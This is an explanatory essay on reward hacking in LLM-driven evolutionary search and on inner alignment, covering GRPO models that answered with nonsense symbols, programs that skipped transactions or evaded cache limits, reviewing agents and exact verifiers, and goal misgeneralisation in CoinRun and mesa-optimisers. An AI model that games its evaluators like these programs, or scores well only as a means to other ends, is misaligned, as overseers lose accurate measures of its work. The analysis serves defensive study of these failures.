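| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| ES, smaller noise | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| ES, larger noise | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

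With no penalty or a weak one, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in short strings of nonsense symbols. The ES never did, although it earned similar rewards. The ES also gave much more consistent results, and its models generally stayed closer to the original. The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward, so they understate how far GRPO's models could move from the original.

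Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an ES rewards the average score of a neighbourhood of models, so a narrow exploit does badly, just as a tall, narrow peak loses to a lower, broader one when mutation is frequent. The second is that GRPO picks every token at random, which gives it many chances to produce a nonsense symbol and then reinforce it. In the ES, each copy has random changes to its weights but always chooses its most likely token. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

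Suppose an honest model scores 0.9, and 95% of its noisy copies keep this score while the rest score zero. The copies average 0.86. If an exploit scores 1 but only 30% of its copies keep that score, they average 0.3, so the ES favours the honest model. But if the exploit scored four times as much as the honest model, like the one-transaction schedules, its copies would average 1.08 and the ES would favour it. The ES would also favour an exploit that scores 1 and keeps that score in nearly all copies. Such an exploit is quite possible, because noise can be less likely to disrupt a model that leaves out part of a task than one that does the task well.

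The length task doesn't test either possibility, because a correct short answer already earns the maximum reward and nonsense can at best match it. A fairer test would use a measure on which the exploit scores higher than any honest answer.

The experiment was also very small, as Qiu and colleagues trained the models on just two questions and evaluated them on eight. None of the eight ES runs in the table showed hacking, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. The reported rewards are puzzling because they are all close to 0.9, while the formula can't give a value above zero, so they must be on some other scale. GRPO stopped hacking once β reached 0.0167, with a reward almost as high as the best ES reward, so the main advantage of ES on this task was that nobody had to find the right penalty.

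The result doesn't apply to LLM-driven program evolution, which scores and keeps individual programs, so a single exploit can take over the population even if any small change would break it.

### Closing the loopholes

Simple checks can prevent both the cache and scheduling exploits. Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator reject any program that doesn't keep the permitted number of tokens. Because the evaluator rejects the program instead of giving it a low score, gains elsewhere can't make up for the violation. The scheduling evaluator could compare each schedule with the full list of 100 transactions, which would have ruled out the best programs of both AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve. Oved and colleagues kept the faulty evaluator to make their results comparable with earlier work, so earlier scores on this benchmark may also come from schedules that leave out transactions.

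Developers also need to enforce the limits on what a search may edit. Google Cloud recommends checking that all code outside the editable section is unchanged, which would have caught the edit that ruined the later cache run. It also suggests keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model can't read. That makes deliberate exploits harder to write, but it wouldn't have stopped the cache exploit, which required no knowledge of the evaluator.

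Held-out tests, which play no part in selection, work well against luck and overfitting. Kramár and colleagues used them to find that part of their probes' progress wasn't real. Held-out tests are much less effective when they contain the same loophole as the tests used for selection. The no-op cache programs scored 95.6 on the full test as well as in the search, because neither evaluation measured how many tokens they kept. Likewise, a program that drops transactions will score well on any new workload with the same evaluator. To catch such exploits, developers need to measure something different, such as the number of tokens kept or the amount of work completed.

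**Reviewing agents.** Ishibashi and colleagues had a second language model inspect each program and remove those that appeared to exploit the scoring. They tested two models as program writers, with two runs per condition. The reviewer was always the weaker of the two:

| Model writing the programs | Access to records of earlier attempts | Programs per run | Share flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
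| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 87 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 101 | 0% |

They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The unreviewed runs support this, since only the stronger model reached impossible scores. But they tested only one task, and the flagged programs in a run may share a few ancestors and so not be independent. The percentages also depend on the reviewer's judgement, and the weaker model may have missed subtle exploits or flagged legitimate programs.

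The review kept impossible scores out of the results but didn't lead to better circle packings. For the stronger model, the table in Ishibashi and colleagues' paper gives a best valid score of 2.63599 in both conditions without review, and 2.63599 and 2.63110 in the two with it, although the paper says review helped this model. The weaker model had no exploits to remove, and its scores were lower with review. Reviewing used tokens that could have been used to generate more programs. On this task, discarding every score above 3 worked at least as well and took almost no computation, but only because the highest possible total is easy to calculate.

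Bäuerle and colleagues used a reviewing agent to look for known weaknesses in the evaluation function before an experiment began. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the runs. This is to be expected, since the agent was looking for loopholes that people had already seen.

**Exact verifiers.** For some mathematical problems, developers can remove almost all loopholes. The evolved program returns only plain numbers, and a separate verifier checks them and calculates the score. When the task is to pack 26 circles into a square, the verifier checks that every circle is inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, then adds up the radii. The verifier never runs the evolved program's code, so a custom list with a false length can't affect the score.

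The arithmetic also has to be exact. If the verifier tolerated overlaps of one millionth to allow for rounding, a program could add half a millionth to every radius and raise its score by 0.000013. That is more than the difference between 2.63598 and 2.63599, two of the best scores in the circle-packing experiment.

An exact verifier works only when the designers can state the whole goal as conditions that a computer can check. It can confirm that a cache program kept 12% of the tokens, but the designers still need a benchmark to test whether the program kept the most useful ones. They also have to measure how fast a CUDA kernel runs, because the verifier can't calculate it.

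Most teams therefore combine several checks and improve them as exploits appear. Kramár and colleagues start with a small search, look at measures that the search doesn't optimise, fix any problems, then run a larger search. The AlphaEvolve users similarly did short trial runs before experiments lasting several days. Small runs expose common exploits using little compute, but they are much less likely to reveal rare ones, which may appear only in the large run.

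If 5% of runs produce an exploit and reviewers catch 95% of these exploits, one run in 400 ends with an undetected exploit. The chance of at least one is about 10% in a search with 40 runs and 92% in a search with 1,000. If the exploit outscores every legitimate program, this is also the chance that the developers choose an exploit. To reduce the risk for 1,000 runs to 10%, reviewers would have to catch about 99.8% of exploits. This calculation assumes that they miss exploits independently. If most runs find the same exploit, reviewers may catch it every time or never.

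## Would an evolved agent want to score well?

An evolved agent can have the best possible score without aiming at a high score. Selection acts only on what candidates do during evaluation, so two agents that behave identically in every evaluation are equally fit, even if their goals differ. Even if evolution converges on the best strategy, the winner could behave in many different ways once it leaves the test environment.

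An agent aims at an outcome if it predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the actions it expects to lead to that outcome. Many successful agents instead follow rules that happened to work.

### Three robots with the same score

Suppose a team evolves robots to put parcels into a collection box. The fitness measure is the reading on a counter inside the box. A trial lasts 100 seconds, each delivery takes ten, and the box always stands at the middle of the north wall. Three robots reach the top score of 10:

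- The north robot carries every parcel to the middle of the north wall and lets go.
- The box robot looks for the box and puts the parcels into it.
- The score robot does whatever it predicts will raise the counter most, which in these trials means delivering parcels.

The team then changes one thing at a time and counts the parcels delivered:

| Situation | North robot | Box robot | Score robot |
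|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the trials | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Box at the south wall | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Counter also counts one hand wave per second | 10 | 10 | 0 (the counter reads 100) |
| No counter | 10 | 10 | No reason to deliver any |

In the original trials, only genetic drift can change the shares of the three robots. If the team moves the box in 2% of trials, the north robot scores 9.8 on average. If robots reproduce in proportion to their scores, the ratio of north robots to box robots then falls by 2% per generation, reaching a hundredth of its starting value after about 230 generations.

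But moving the box doesn't distinguish the box robot from the score robot. They behave differently only when the counter is wrong or missing, and when it is wrong, the score robot gets the higher score. So more varied trials remove the north robot but give the box robot no advantage over the score robot.

### Evolved drives in animals and people

Researchers who study human evolution had a similar argument about people. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Some of these mechanisms pursue goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides are sure that none has maximum fitness as its goal, and they doubt that any computational system could have such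 a goal. They name Alexander and Turke as holding somewhat contrary views.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman salting her eggs. They would ask what evolved taste for salt she has, and how that taste matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, whereas someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt increases her fitness. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides argue that behaviour is adaptive today only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism. An essay on Read the Sequences makes the same point about taste buds, which suited a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit but now operate in one with cheap chocolate.

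Contraception is the usual example of how an evolved drive can stop increasing fitness. The writer Robert Wright, quoted in Econlib (2010), says that natural selection gave people a love of sex and then of the resulting children, but no overwhelming conscious desire to have children. Those drives were enough to ensure reproduction until contraception let people have sex without conceiving.

The example is weaker than it looks. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* points out that people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, also have smaller families than farmers. People also want children for their own sake, and have always weighed this desire against others. Modern couples with few children may therefore be weighing the same desires as their ancestors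 in new circumstances. But these are still separate drives, and none of them is a drive for fitness.

### Why a drive can outscore the real goal

Economists have asked why evolution didn't simply make people want offspring. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) compares natural selection to an employer and the individual to an employee, each with only part of the relevant information. According to SFU's abstract, a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for an animal, but only the animal can find out where the food is today. An animal that wants food for its own sake and uses its local knowledge can make the best choice without learning why food matters.

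An animal that cared only about descendants would also learn very slowly. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, call this a small-sample problem. Suppose a new food raises the chance that a child survives from 50% to 60%. A parent would need nearly 400 children on each diet to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the parent instead likes certain nutrients, it can learn something useful from a single meal.

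*Evolution of utilities* (2011) adds that the strength of pleasures and pains is limited, and that an agent tends to make mistakes when two options feel almost equally good. If feelings tracked fitness exactly, the options in many everyday choices would feel too similar to tell apart reliably. A drive that exaggerates the difference could lead to better choices.

Selection for a higher score can therefore favour agents that don't aim at the score. The argument only partly applies to evolved AI. Many fitness measures give a score within seconds, so an agent that can see its scores could learn from thousands of them. A computer can also calculate the measure, so Tooby and Cosmides's doubt that a system could represent such a goal has much less force.

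### Learned goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies this distinction to machine learning, separating what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that do well on an objective it represents internally. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal workings, and two systems can behave the same way even if only one of them is an optimiser.

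When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion used in training, which for an evolved AI is the fitness measure. Once training ends, the network's actions depend only on the mesa-objective. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to anything red.

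So there are two gaps between what the designers want and what the agent pursues. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the designers' goal and the fitness measure, where Goodhart's law applies, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the measure and the agent's own objective. A perfect fitness measure would give only outer alignment. Hubinger and colleagues also describe agents that understand the measure and score well only as a means to some other end. In the trials, such an agent would look exactly like the score robot.

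### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but appears to pursue a different goal.

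A success rate alone can hide this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, only slightly more often than the baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%. The difference could easily come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The same work presents a method called ACE, whose agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. The ACE agent had continued learning in the altered levels, though without rewards.

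More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. A maze agent rewarded for reaching cheese in the top right corner needed more variation. It kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

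Sometimes training doesn't determine a right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though its training rewards were consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for the chests. After training in levels where keys were scarce, they played levels with twice as many keys as chests. There they routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

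The reward in these games had no loophole, so the experiments are good evidence that a correct measure isn't enough. They are weaker evidence that the agents had goals in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because Langosco and colleagues inferred the goals from behaviour. An agent may run right without any internal representation of the right-hand end. The same ambiguity exists under evolution, but these agents were small networks trained by gradient methods in simple games, so the experiments can't show how often a large evolved system would end up with the wrong goal.

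### Evolving the reward itself

Evolution can also select what an agent finds rewarding and let the agent learn its behaviour during its lifetime. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) traces this idea to a 1991 algorithm by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Each agent inherits the starting weights of two networks. One chooses actions and changes with experience, while the other evaluates situations and stays fixed for life. Selection then favours agents whose inborn evaluations teach them useful behaviour.

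If only one agent is learning, there is a best reward to evolve towards, namely the one that leads to the highest fitness after learning. If all the agents are learning, each one's environment keeps changing, and so does the best reward. Abrantes and colleagues conclude that the evolution of the reward then has no clear fixed point. They propose replacing the evolved reward with one that always matches fitness, a method they call Evolution via Evolutionary Reward (EvER). At each step an agent earns

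reward = Σ (share of its genes that agent j also carries), summed over all living agents j

The sum includes the agent itself, so an agent with 32 genes that lives alongside a relative sharing 16 of them and a stranger sharing 4 gets a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.625. When it dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that live on, with later copies counting for less.

Abrantes and colleagues trained agents with this reward in a small grid world. The agents first learned to attack everyone, and attacks within families rose as the population grew. They then began to recognise relatives and spare them. Finally, old infertile agents let younger ones eat them, which passed on their stored food. Agents evolved with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, formed smaller populations, and when the researchers put both kinds of family in one world, the CMA-ES families quickly went extinct.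 The comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution strategies, because CMA-ES isn't designed for opponents that are also learning.

EvER makes the reward match fitness, but it doesn't ensure that the agents want copies of their genes. CoinRun's reward also matched its measure exactly, and the agent still learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The EvER agents might likewise have learned to spare whatever looks like a relative. To find out, researchers would have to place them in a world where some agents look like relatives but aren't.

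### Would score-seekers win in the end?

Some people expect that a long enough search in a varied enough environment would replace fixed drives with direct pursuit of fitness. The opening post of the online discussion *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own optimization standards?* describes a scenario in which human evolution continues undisturbed until it produces a pure fitness-maximiser. One participant doubts that instincts could outperform a smart agent that reasons from scratch in a complicated environment. *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?* (Robson, 2001) gives this view some formal support. Individuals whose utility depends on the rate at which they produce expected offspring can adapt quickly when they don't know in advance which options are best.

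The main counterargument, from the same discussion, is that in a stable environment, agents that do the best thing by instinct would outcompete those that have to work it out. Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values*, likewise notes that evolved values need to be equivalent to wanting descendants only in the environments where selection took place.

In the parcel robot example, the disagreement depends on how often the counter fails and how much a failure can raise the score. Suppose the score robot spends 2% of its time working out how to raise the counter, so it scores 9.8 in normal trials and 98 in trials where the counter also counts hand waves. If the counter never fails, the box robot scores higher. If it fails in more than about one trial in 440, the score robot has the higher average. Even a rare loophole can therefore favour pursuing the score directly, provided the gain is very large.

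But evolution could also produce a box robot with a habit of waving at the counter. If the same fault recurred, this habit would work as well as reasoning and take less time. Pursuing the score directly has a lasting advantage only if the agent keeps meeting opportunities that none of its ancestors met and can find out how the evaluator scores it. Self-designing AIs that read about their own evaluations would meet both conditions far better than a controller for a walking robot would.

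### What the human case says about AI

Many writers on AI safety take human evolution as a warning, because selection for genetic fitness produced people who want other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that technologies such as contraception broke the link between human behaviour and fitness because they arrived in one burst that was very fast relative to natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues also use the comparison, but they call it an evocative analogy and don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

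*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues, by contrast, that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own measure. It adds that if intelligent species commonly stopped reproducing, there should be traces of others that did. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that human drives have already ruined human fitness. But it doesn't show that people aim at fitness, since their drives could have produced the same success without that aim. The argument also relies on a single species whose circumstances are still changing quickly.

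Another objection is that natural selection never selected for fitness itself. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* compares natural selection to a breeder who wants pale moths. The breeder is selecting for colour, and the moths' fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favours pale ones. Natural selection has favoured different traits at different times, and people still largely pursue what it favoured, such as the care of children. On this view, an AI selected for one constant thing should be more likely to pursue it. CoinRun is a problem for this argument because the criterion there was also constant, yet training favoured running right exactly as strongly as getting the coin, so either could count as what the AI was selected for.

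Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that human evolution is a different kind of process from AI training. Evolution shapes a brain's learning system, and the brain then learns for itself. At two updates per second, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one small step. Ancient and modern people each learned in their own surroundings, so Pope treats them as separate training runs rather than one trained system in two environments. He therefore thinks their behaviour provides no evidence about how a trained AI would act in a new setting.

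This is a strong objection to using contraception as evidence, but it doesn't apply to the game experiments, because those agents did move to new levels after training. For an evolved AI, the objection's strength depends on the method. An evolution strategy that adjusts a language model's weights directly involves no separate learner, so the human case is a poor guide. If evolution instead selects inborn rewards for agents that then learn for themselves, as in Ackley and Littman's algorithm, there are two levels, which Pope considers unique to biology, though the imbalance between them is much smaller.
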